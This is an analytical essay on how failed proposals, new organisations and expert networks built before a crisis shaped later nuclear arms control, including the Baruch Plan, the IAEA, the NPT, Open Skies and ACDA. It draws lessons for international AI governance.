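# Building institutions and networks before a crisis: how early work shapes later control of technology

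## The argument and its parts

Agreements that limit dangerous technologies often follow earlier attempts that failed. Governments reject a plan, and the people who drafted it move to other posts or found organisations. Years later, after an accident or a near-war, officials sign an agreement that resembles part of the rejected plan. Several writers on security and on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore argue that anyone who wants limits on a technology should draft proposals, build institutions and get to know the other side's experts before a crisis, even while nobody in power is ready to act. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a report from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, applies this argument to AI, using cases such as the financial crisis of 2007–08. Most of the older cases involve nuclear weapons.

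The usual example begins with the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in June 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed all atomic work that was dangerous to world security. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained in the December vote, which amounted to a veto, and the arms race went ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, put the number of nuclear weapons at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959. Yet within about 25 years of the vote, an international agency was inspecting nuclear material, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in the atmosphere, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was in force.

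These later agreements fell well short of the 1946 plan. The five states that had bombs kept them, and no international authority ever owned a uranium mine. The question is how rivals who could not agree on that plan came to accept inspection and binding limits while still competing. In *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, an opinion article on military AI, Anja Manuel notes that the first treaties took almost two decades and insists that the early efforts were not wasted. Her reasons concern future talks about AI, where experts and officials would get to know each other and repeated meetings would show which uses all sides consider unacceptable. She does not explain how the early nuclear efforts contributed to the later treaties.

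### The agreements, 1946 to 1996

*Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the dates and terms of most of the agreements below. The *Statute* is the founding text of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

| Year | Agreement | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan (a United States proposal, which failed) | Would have put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority |
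| 1956 | Statute of the IAEA (in force 1957) | Founded the agency that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material |
| 1963 | Hotline agreement (United States, Soviet Union) | Set up a direct communications link between the two governments |
| 1963 | Partial Test-Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Barred states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and required them to accept IAEA inspection |
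| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (United States, Soviet Union) | Limited defences against ballistic missiles |
| 1986 | Two conventions on nuclear accidents | Required states to give early notice of accidents that could affect other countries, and set terms for assistance |
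| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (United States, Soviet Union) | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| 1991 | START I (United States, Soviet Union) | Cut long-range missiles, heavy bombers and the warheads they carry |
| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Banned chemical weapons and founded a body to implement the ban |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | Would ban every nuclear test explosion, including those underground |

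### Terms

- *Governance scaffolding* means the proposals, organisations and working relationships that exist before a crisis and that people can use in responding to it. One piece of it was an American-led draft amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, which according to Chatham House was ready years before the politics were.
- *Arms control* means agreements or practices by which rivals limit weapons or reduce the risk of war, without necessarily disarming. The 1963 hotline removed no weapon and still counts.
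- *Verification* is the means by which the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. An IAEA inspector who compares the uranium at a reactor with the operator's records is doing verification; the agency's own word for this inspection and accounting is safeguards.
- A *policy window* is a limited period in which governments can adopt a measure that was politically impossible before. Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, gives the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example: the race to build warships ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need of more ships.
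- A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem, as the reactor disaster at Chernobyl did for nuclear safety in 1986.
- *Track II diplomacy* means unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival states, as distinct from official negotiation (Track I). The Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met from 1957 onwards, are the best-known case.

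### Three claims

The argument consists of three claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true. Writers on the subject tend to present them as one.

The first claim is that people reuse failed proposals. A rejected plan leaves behind a text, a technical analysis and a record of who objected to what, and later negotiators can start from these. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, credits the Baruch Plan with a legacy in nuclear safeguards. Congress also returned to the plan, though for its lesson rather than its design. After the American–Soviet agreements of 1972, with a second round of talks on strategic arms ahead, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the reasons the plan failed in 1946 as useful reading for the next negotiation.

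Resemblance between an old plan and a later treaty proves little, because anyone trying to stop states from making uranium bombs will soon think of keeping count of the uranium, whether or not they have read a document from 1946. The claim needs documentary evidence, such as wording carried from one draft to the next, a drafter who worked on both documents, or a minute in which an official cites the older plan. If the archives showed that later negotiators didn't know of their predecessors' work, the claim would fail. It would also be weaker if the early failure did lasting damage, say by convincing each side that the other's proposals were propaganda. There is some reason to worry about this. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the American government had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, and that the Soviet government was also considering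 the propaganda value.

The second claim is that founding organisations builds competence and relationships. After some years at an agency or an institute, a specialist knows which measurements are feasible and whom to call in the other government, and ministers have learned whether to believe her. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, attributes most of the value of research to this competence and these relationships, and expects that any blueprint written many years in advance is almost certain to fail. His view is hard to reconcile with the first claim. If old blueprints are almost worthless as blueprints, then a failed proposal mainly leaves behind the people who worked on it, and a campaigner with limited money should spend it on staff rather than draft treaties.

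A crisis in which newcomers did all the useful work would count against this second claim. The estimates in *The scramble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, make this a serious possibility. It estimates that fewer than 100 full-time equivalents are now thinking seriously about how to monitor and verify the most advanced AI systems. It says a sudden mobilisation could multiply that number by a hundred or a thousand, with an even steeper rise in senior people who have spent decades in fields such as arms control. The small early group might then matter very little, or it might matter more than before because the newcomers would need somebody to tell them what has already failed. Head counts aren't enough to determine which would happen. Relationships can also be useless, for example if two experts trust each other completely but neither has any influence with a minister.

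A new organisation can also be useful in a crisis. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware locked computers across the National Health Service, and Chatham House credits the centre's technical standing with enabling it to coordinate the response. The claim therefore requires some of the competence to be in place when a crisis begins, but not decades of preparation.

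The third claim is that a crisis leads people to act on the drafts and relationships. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known short statement of this claim in the 1982 preface to his book *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that when it comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around" (reprinted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises*, 2023). He thought the basic job of people like himself was to develop alternatives to existing policy and keep them available until a crisis came.

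Friedman was writing as an advocate of free markets, and he gave no way to test his maxim. He also left out organisations, describing only ideas that lie around until somebody picks them up. His claim that only a crisis produces real change is stronger than the argument needs. In the political scientist John Kingdon's theory, policy windows can also open for more ordinary reasons, such as a change of government, and the naval treaty of 1922 owed more to exhausted budgets than to any single disaster.

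A crisis that found people well prepared and still led to nothing would be stronger evidence against the claim. The aftermath of Hiroshima looks like such a case. Few events have shocked the world as much, and American officials had a detailed plan within eight months, but no agreement followed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of rupture in world affairs can turn proposals that would normally look naive into official policy, but in 1946 they became the official policy of only one government. The claim holds only in a weaker form, in which a crisis makes agreement more likely but much else has to be in place.

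The timing also has rival explanations. The Lowy Institute's *AI's Oppenheimer moment* argues from nuclear history that major powers agree to arms control only once they have reached parity. On this view, the treaties of the 1960s and 1970s had to wait until Soviet weapons production caught up, and neither a frightening crisis nor a draft kept ready would have brought them about sooner. Parity fits the agreements of 1972 better than the 1963 test ban, which the Soviet Union signed when its arsenal was several times smaller than the American one. American leaders also had motives unrelated to earlier plans. In the 1960s and 1970s they used arms control as one way to manage wider problems, including the future of a divided Germany.

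Choosing between such explanations means asking what would have happened without the draft, the organisation or the crisis, which nobody can test directly. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that their own episode is to some extent a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to put less weight on how it ended than on how decision-makers took in information, formed beliefs and made plans. The same advice applies to any of the agreements in the table. The fact that a treaty followed a crisis is weak evidence of what caused it, and a record of officials turning to an existing draft or telephoning a particular person is much stronger.

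### Two arguments that resemble it

The three claims do not justify welcoming disaster, though some people may mean them that way. Chatham House writes that crises "guarantee neither progress on governance nor good practice". The Covid-19 pandemic killed more than 7 million people by the official count, and between 19 and 36 million by estimates of excess deaths, yet it left behind few lasting international arrangements for dealing with the next such threat. When a crisis does lead to new rules, they may be bad or one-sided. After the financial crisis, the advanced economies dominated the bodies that rewrote banking regulation, and poorer countries that had suffered from the crash had little say. A crisis gives an opening to anyone with a plan, good or bad. Economic Sociology follows Friedman's remark with a reference to Naomi Klein, a critic of the use of crises to push through free-market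 policies.

Preparation cannot replace political will either. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, not even a duty to report or a forum for raising concerns. They call this a political choice, and the timing supports this view. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although they still knew how to inspect missile bases. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to a rare combination of mutual trust and a strong sense of vulnerability on both sides.

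New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Few rivals have ever had more groundwork to draw on: half a century of treaty texts, a standing commission for compliance disputes, and officials with long experience of inspections. The two governments let the treaty lapse anyway, as they had earlier let go of the ABM and INF treaties. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes states relying more on nuclear weapons as instruments of power, reversing decades of work to reduce their numbers and role.

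Wan and colleagues think the right procedure can partly make up for a lack of political will. They cite the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which a group of states launched in 2007 after vetoes had blocked progress in the existing forum. The group committed to a shared goal before negotiations began, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and let civil society groups take part. The process produced a convention with 111 signatories by Wan and colleagues' count, though the United States, Russia and China did not sign.

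## What a failed proposal leaves behind

Baruch's proposal of June 1946 revised a document only three months old. That January, Secretary of State James Byrnes had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy, and the committee gave the drafting to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war, shaped much of its thinking, and the other three members were executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. They spent seven weeks on almost nothing else. Historians usually call the result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants offered it as "a place to begin, a foundation on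 which to build".

### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The consultants started from the idea most people had in 1945, that states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, and concluded unanimously that it could not work. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium. The inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, because they could not look for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. Yet few able scientists would want a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors would also be accusing a government whenever they asked an awkward question, and the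 resulting suspicion would give states a reason to cheat.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own uranium mines and run every plant able to produce bomb material. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so an organisation that controlled it could control the whole field. States would keep the safer work, such as research and most power stations, under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

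Part of the scheme was technically impossible, as Zaidi and Dafoe note. The consultants expected the Authority to hand out "denatured" material that would run a power station but could not be made into a weapon.

### Two plans that each asked the other side to go first

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous plants but changed three things. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he moved mining and refining towards private industry. He also wanted to begin with a survey of the world's uranium, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn halfway through and lost little. Finally, in his speech of 14 June 1946, he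 demanded that violators be punished swiftly and that the permanent members of the Security Council have no right to block the punishment.

The quarrel over the veto took up much of the talks, although the clause would probably have made little difference. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would have been a threat of war, whatever the voting rules.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All states would sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each would then pass its own laws against violations, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would disarm before anyone had agreed on how to check the others. *Atomic Energy Control*, an N.Z. Press Association dispatch from New York, reports that Gromyko told a private meeting on 31 July that the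 Security Council could also impose sanctions, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French scientist, advised his country's delegation at these talks and later chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, he explains the deadlock by what each side relied on for its safety. The United States was shrinking its army and relied on the bomb to hold back Soviet divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on hiding the location of its factories from American bombers. Each plan required the other side to give up its main protection first.

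On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for a report containing Baruch's principles. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the vote for the New York Herald Tribune as an adoption. That was formally correct, but the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto.

The Soviet position had meanwhile changed. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its case was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's cables, shows that Foreign Minister Molotov proposed permanent inspection bodies on 7 November and Stalin approved them two days later. In June 1947 Gromyko presented a fuller plan. States would keep their own mines and reactors, and an International Control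 Commission would periodically send inspectors, who could weigh and measure material, check the accounts and investigate suspected violations. The plan still required the ban on weapons to take effect first, and the Western majority rejected it in April 1948 by nine votes to two. The UN Atomic Energy Commission reported an impasse the following month, after more than 200 meetings.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, had distrusted each other since early 1945, and were both building bombs while they talked. Gromyko himself concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

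### What later drafters kept

The planners of 1946 had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. By the time Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, American officials thought this was no longer possible, because either side might have hidden bombs or material that no inspector could find. Eisenhower therefore proposed something much smaller. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953, he asked the nuclear powers to donate uranium and other material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. Stocks available for weapons would gradually shrink. He said governments could start on this without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of designing a worldwide inspection system. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, reads this as an attempt to keep the new agency from failing as the Baruch Plan had.

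The Soviet government at first dismissed the proposal, and the United States went ahead without Soviet support. The State Department wrote an outline in March 1954, Britain supplied the first full draft that December, and eight Western countries and uranium producers worked on a revised version. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join. A group of twelve, now including India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia, settled most of the Statute over eight weeks in early 1956.

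Very little of the 1946 design survived.

| Element of the Baruch Plan | IAEA Statute (1956) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Who carried it forward, or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership of dangerous plants | Dropped; a bank of donated material took its place on paper | Dropped | Eisenhower proposed the bank; Congress bypassed it |
| Inspection | Weakened: only for projects the agency assists or that states submit | Kept for states without nuclear weapons, on all their peaceful nuclear material | American and British drafters; both superpowers in the 1960s |
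| Control of fissile material | Weakened: mainly accounting, with little custody | Weakened: accounting, with no cap on quantities | The IAEA and its inspectors |
| Sanctions without a veto | Dropped: violations go to the Security Council | Dropped | The Soviet Union, which defended the veto throughout |

The bank of material hardly got started. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, but the Soviet Union pledged only 50 kg and Britain only 20 kg. Many members of Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly, so that the United States could choose the customers and apply its own checks. Fischer adds that no technical scheme could have shrunk the American and Soviet arsenals until the two governments decided to shrink them.

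Inspection survived but started slowly. Joining the IAEA did not oblige a state to accept inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, the agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first safeguards inspection in 1962. Its role grew only with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, had proposed the idea of such a treaty to the General Assembly in 1958, and in the early 1960s the two superpowers found that they both wanted one. They presented identical drafts in 1967 but left the article on safeguards blank, because they still disagreed about whether the IAEA or Western Europe's own nuclear agency, Euratom, should inspect plants there. The final text required IAEA safeguards but allowed groups of states to make their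 agreements with the agency jointly.

This treaty is close to what the consultants of 1946 had rejected: a promise not to build bombs, backed by inspectors. Its drafters could accept the arrangement because they asked less of it. The treaty left existing arsenals alone, and the inspectors dealt mostly with countries that had a few reactors and had agreed in principle to do without weapons. Röhrlich, the historian of the agency, makes the general point in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof ones.

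Hardly any of the failed proposal's wording survived, but knowing the objections to it remained useful. By 1953 everybody knew that the Soviet Union would accept neither foreign ownership of its plants nor the loss of its veto, so negotiators did not spend another two years learning this. The victors of the war had also made an early attempt at the narrower aim of barring only some states from having atomic weapons. In February 1947, weeks after the vote on Baruch's report, they signed peace treaties that imposed this ban on Italy, Romania and three other defeated states. Goldschmidt takes these clauses as proof that nobody still believed in a universal ban. The clauses also treated some countries differently from others, as the NPT later would.

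The technical analysis survived on paper, but senior officials did not always know it. When Molotov objected in 1954 that Atoms for Peace would spread weapon-grade material around the world, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles doubted him. Gerard Smith, an American official, had to tell Dulles that Molotov was right. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published by the State Department, had made the same point eight years earlier. The Soviets then asked how the Americans would prevent the spread, and Smith recalled that the best answer available was that "ways could be found".

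### A test for descent

The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024), also reviewing Roehrlich's book, says the IAEA emerged from the failed commission. Documents, shared authors or explicit citations connecting the two would be evidence that the commission influenced the agency and did not just precede it. In a clear recent example of shared authorship, the same California state senator wrote both the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and the one he signed in 2025.

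Files, staff and citations can all mislead as evidence that a failed proposal influenced a later one. A file may lie unread, a person may have changed their mind between two jobs, and a politician may mention a famous predecessor only to sound respectable. The evidence should therefore concern the particular feature that the later proposal supposedly inherited, and it is stronger when that feature is unusual, such as a voting rule that two committees would be unlikely to invent separately.

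Atoms for Peace was partly a legacy of the failed plans of 1946. In April 1952 Acheson, by then secretary of state, appointed Oppenheimer to chair a panel on disarmament. The panel advised the government to tell the public about the arms race and to seek limits that would leave neither side fearing a sudden knockout blow. Eisenhower's speechwriter started from its report. Two leading figures of 1946 therefore contributed to the 1953 speech, but its proposal for a bank of nuclear material does not seem to have come from them. Fischer traces that idea to Eisenhower himself, in September 1953. A paper from the Eisenhower Library, put online by the advocacy group ICAAD, summarises the American and Soviet proposals of 1946 and 1947. It shows that the history was on file, but not that anyone drafting the speech used it. The clearest influence was that Eisenhower knew how the Baruch Plan had ended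 and designed his own plan to avoid the same outcome.

The known drafts of the Statute go back to the outline of March 1954, which the State Department based on Eisenhower's speech. The agency's term for its inspections, "safeguards", is older than the Baruch Plan. Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had called for "effective reciprocal and enforceable safeguards" in November 1945, and the commission's mandate used the word again two months later. This weakens the credit that Los Alamos gives to Baruch. The veto's link to the Statute is better documented. *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946) relayed to Moscow Baruch's demand that the great powers not use the veto to protect violators. Ten years later the Soviet Union protected the same interest by proposing the clause that sends security questions from the IAEA to the Security Council, where it could use its veto.

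The step from the IAEA to the NPT passes easily, because the treaty names the agency, its Statute and its safeguards system.

The Soviet plan of 1947 is the most awkward case, because it looks more like the NPT than any other early proposal does. It included national ownership, periodic inspection by an international staff and a right to peaceful research, which Goldschmidt compares to the "inalienable" right in the treaty's fourth article. Gromyko, who had presented the plan, was present when the Soviet Union signed the NPT in 1968. Yet Goldschmidt observes that Soviet negotiators never pointed out that the West was now adopting an approach it had once refused with contempt. They had good reason to say so if they remembered the plan as a serious offer. Without a document that connects the plan to the treaty, the likeness proves only that people working on the same problem twice reached a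 similar answer.

### Open Skies, 1955 to 1992

Eisenhower made a second American proposal at the Geneva summit in July 1955. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, so that neither could secretly prepare a surprise attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, called it espionage and refused. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union without permission a year later, and from 1960 satellites took over much of the photography.

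President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in a speech in Texas in May 1989. He used the old name, described Eisenhower's offer and proposed to try it again, this time including the allies of both sides. He presented it as a test of how serious the Soviet leadership was about openness. Talks began in Ottawa in February 1990 but stalled over how much territory the Soviet Union would open to flights, a dispute that was resolved only after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992.

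This counts as descent by the test, since Bush openly cited the earlier proposal. But he inherited little from it. Eisenhower had left a name and one central exchange but no treaty text, so the negotiators of the 1990s had to write the rules themselves. They dropped the blueprints and added yearly flight quotas, limits on cameras, observers from the inspected country on board, and a right for every member to obtain the pictures. Those provisions address Khrushchev's complaint about spying, though the drafters may not have had him in mind.

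The citation also does not show that the 1955 proposal made the treaty possible. By 1989, satellites had made aerial photographs much less revealing than they would have been in 1955, and the Soviet government wanted better relations. Another president could have proposed shared flights without knowing about the earlier proposal. The precedent probably did make the idea easier to explain and defend.

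### The damage a failure can do

Failed proposals can also make later agreement harder. There is some evidence of this from 1946 to 1953, and the best of it comes from a man who thought he had helped cause the problem.

When Gromyko presented his inspection plan in June 1947, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He thought the plan worth serious study, but the Western delegations gave it only a few meetings. They were busy that summer working out the American scheme in detail, down to who would own uranium still in the ground, although the Americans knew the scheme could not work without the Soviet Union. Goldschmidt recalls that the Western experts were so convinced of the case for international ownership that they could not see the merits of anything less. He helped write the statement rejecting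 the Soviet plan on the grounds that it was unrealistic to expect states to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that nobody could make them. He points out that by 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had renounced them without that assurance by joining the NPT.

The Soviet position hardened too. In October 1946 Molotov was already denouncing the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. When the majority proposed suspending the commission in 1948, the Ukrainian Soviet delegate told the Security Council, according to the UN record, that the move was meant to wreck the resolutions against atomic weapons. The American and Soviet governments could now each present the other's refusal as proof of bad intentions.

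It is hard to say how much was lost when the negotiation failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In the summer of 1946, Congress passed a law that cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain, but it had begun work on the bill before it saw the plan. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947, a decision Goldschmidt connects with that law. None of these decisions depended on the negotiation failing. Goldschmidt doubts that even willing governments could have finished a convention before the first Soviet test in August 1949. At best, he thinks, advanced talks might have led to an early treaty with two nuclear powers and small arsenals.

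He is also unsure that the Soviet offer was genuine. Moscow may have felt safe promising inspection because it had attached a condition the West was certain to refuse. But the talks did produce the promise, since Molotov proposed inspection bodies after the Americans attacked the Soviet plan for lacking them. The same negotiation that led the Soviet government to accept inspection in principle also left the Western experts unwilling to consider it.

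## How organisations build competence

Gerard Smith, who had to correct Dulles about Atoms for Peace in 1954, went on to direct the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and to negotiate the first American–Soviet limits on strategic weapons. An organisation can pay people like Smith to keep working on a subject in quiet periods. It can also sustain work that someone writing a plan can't do alone. Seismologists need years of recordings and an agreed routine for comparing them to tell a bomb from an earthquake. Negotiators need to know which departments must approve a draft and what each one objected to last time. Ministers are more willing to listen to a specialist whose earlier advice turned out well, but the specialist first needs a post that gives them access to the meeting.

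### Dafoe's two stages

Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, has tried to assess how much of the value of research comes from building competence and contacts. In the first stage of his model, research creates assets. These include technical solutions, a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the reputation and contacts that get those advisers a hearing. In the second stage, someone with power, such as a general, a chief executive or a head of state, draws on these assets to make a decision.

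Dafoe contrasts this with a "product model", in which a funder pays for a written answer to a specific question. Research on Covid-19 vaccines fits the product model well, because everyone knew beforehand what a useful result would look like. In AI governance, nobody knows which decisions will matter, who will make them or what the technology will be able to do by then. He estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of research in the field lies outside the written product.

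That number is Dafoe's judgement. He gives no data for it, and it would be hard to measure. He was running a research centre in the field at the time, so the estimate favours his own work, though he points out that researchers usually have the opposite incentive because they win grants by promising concrete results. He would give the written product a larger share in technical AI safety, but still less than half. He also expects written answers to matter more once a problem becomes urgent and well defined, such as when diplomats drafting the constitution of a new institution need a text.

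Dafoe bases his doubts about early blueprints on the nuclear case. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that the world would need some form of global control. But the negotiations of 1945–46 depended on espionage, the rules of the new Security Council, business interest in nuclear energy, and the personalities of men such as Baruch. Hardly any of this was foreseeable in 1913. Dafoe concludes that the best preparation would have been a pool of experts on many subjects who could adapt what they knew and whom the people "in the room" trusted.

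The example is better evidence against early plans than for competence. The American side in 1946 had Oppenheimer and some very able industrial managers, and the negotiation still failed. Dafoe partly blames Baruch for distorting the consultants' plan and arguing for it badly, which would make this a failure of access. But he and Zaidi judged that other causes were more than enough to make the talks fail. Competence can improve a government's proposal without giving its rival any reason to accept it.

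People can accept his argument and still keep drafting. He thinks it may still be best for funders to judge researchers on their written work, much as governments award science grants on merit while hoping the grants also produce trained graduates and new firms. People who try to write a plan find out where it fails. A campaigner therefore doesn't have to choose between paying for draft treaties and paying for staff, because staff learn much of their trade by drafting.

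### The arms controllers of 1960

In the late 1950s a few dozen Americans worked out a theory of arms control before their government had much use for one. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) describes them as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts whom governments consult and who share beliefs about causes and remedies. In *Introduction*, which opens the same journal issue, Haas (1992) adds that members also share values, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

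Many of the physicists had worked in the wartime laboratories and then joined "summer studies", in which the military asked groups of academics to spend a few months on a problem. One of these, Project Charles, brought in twenty or more physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers. Another group, mostly economists and mathematicians, came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the air force. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues there calculated how many American bombers and missiles would survive a surprise attack.

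Defence work led some advisers to conclusions they had not expected. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, was staff director of the Gaither study of 1957, which examined how to protect the country in a nuclear war. He became convinced that no defence effort could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match it. He first took up disarmament as a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of 18 that Eisenhower brought into the White House after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite.

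These people came to share the belief that one side's vulnerable missiles endanger both sides. If a country's missiles cannot survive a first strike, its leaders will be tempted to fire them at the first sign of an attack, which might be a false alarm. Each side therefore gains if the other's missiles are safe, and rivals who agree on nothing else may still have a reason to negotiate limits. According to a historian whom Adler quotes, most senior officers found this odd. It seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps avoid aiming at Soviet missiles and leave its own cities undefended even if it learned how to defend them.

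Adler describes two camps among the members. One thought that conflicting national interests caused the arms race, while the other thought the weapons themselves caused much of the tension. Both could support the same short-term measures. Henry Kissinger, Edward Teller and the RAND strategist Herman Kahn wrote for the special issue on arms control that Daedalus (1960) published that autumn, as did Wiesner and the economist Thomas Schelling. Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, was one of the best-known opponents of a test ban.

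A summer study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had brought many of them together that year. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) traces two of the field's standard books to the study: Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* and a volume edited by Donald Brennan. Brennan's book, an enlarged edition of the *Daedalus* issue, came out early in 1961 and sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. Kennedy called the original issue the "Bible" on the subject, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*.

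In 1961 Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Rowen, another member of the summer study, took a senior post at the Pentagon. Adler credits the community with much of what officials later used, including a negotiating agenda, methods of verification and conditions for withdrawing from a treaty. He also traces the 1972 limits on missile defence back to the community's ideas.

The new president had read these experts' work and wanted their help, an advantage that few people preparing for a crisis can count on. Adler describes politicians as selecting among ideas that experts supply, so a different president could have selected others. Haas is also cautious about experts' influence, concluding that their networks affect the form of particular policies, while the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments follow their advice. In 1969, Schelling told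 Congress that Americans had come to think differently about nuclear weapons partly because technology had forced them to, and partly because they had spent a decade "thinking and talking and writing and holding hearings".

### An agency for arms control

Kennedy also wanted a permanent staff for arms control. Eisenhower had put Harold Stassen in charge of the subject at the White House, and Stassen clashed with the State Department. In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). John McCloy, who sponsored the bill for the administration, told senators in effect that the subject was too important to be "buried in the State Department".

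Thomas Graham, a former general counsel and acting director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), told the Senate that the State Department's main job is to foster good relations with other countries, while arms control often means accusing them of something (Graham 2008, *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*). A diplomat responsible for relations with Pakistan, for example, will not want to press it about its nuclear programme. When one department handles both, the short-term interest in friendly relations usually wins. ACDA's director could take the case for arms control straight to the president.

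ACDA started with diplomats from the State Department who had already been working on a test ban, and it recruited a team of scientists, which the department lacked. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby, who served on that staff, says he thinks the 1963 test ban would probably have slipped to a second Kennedy term without the agency. Organisations also build competence for a treaty's opponents. The departments that resisted had their own experts, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the warheads and listened to its weapons laboratories, never liked a ban on all tests.

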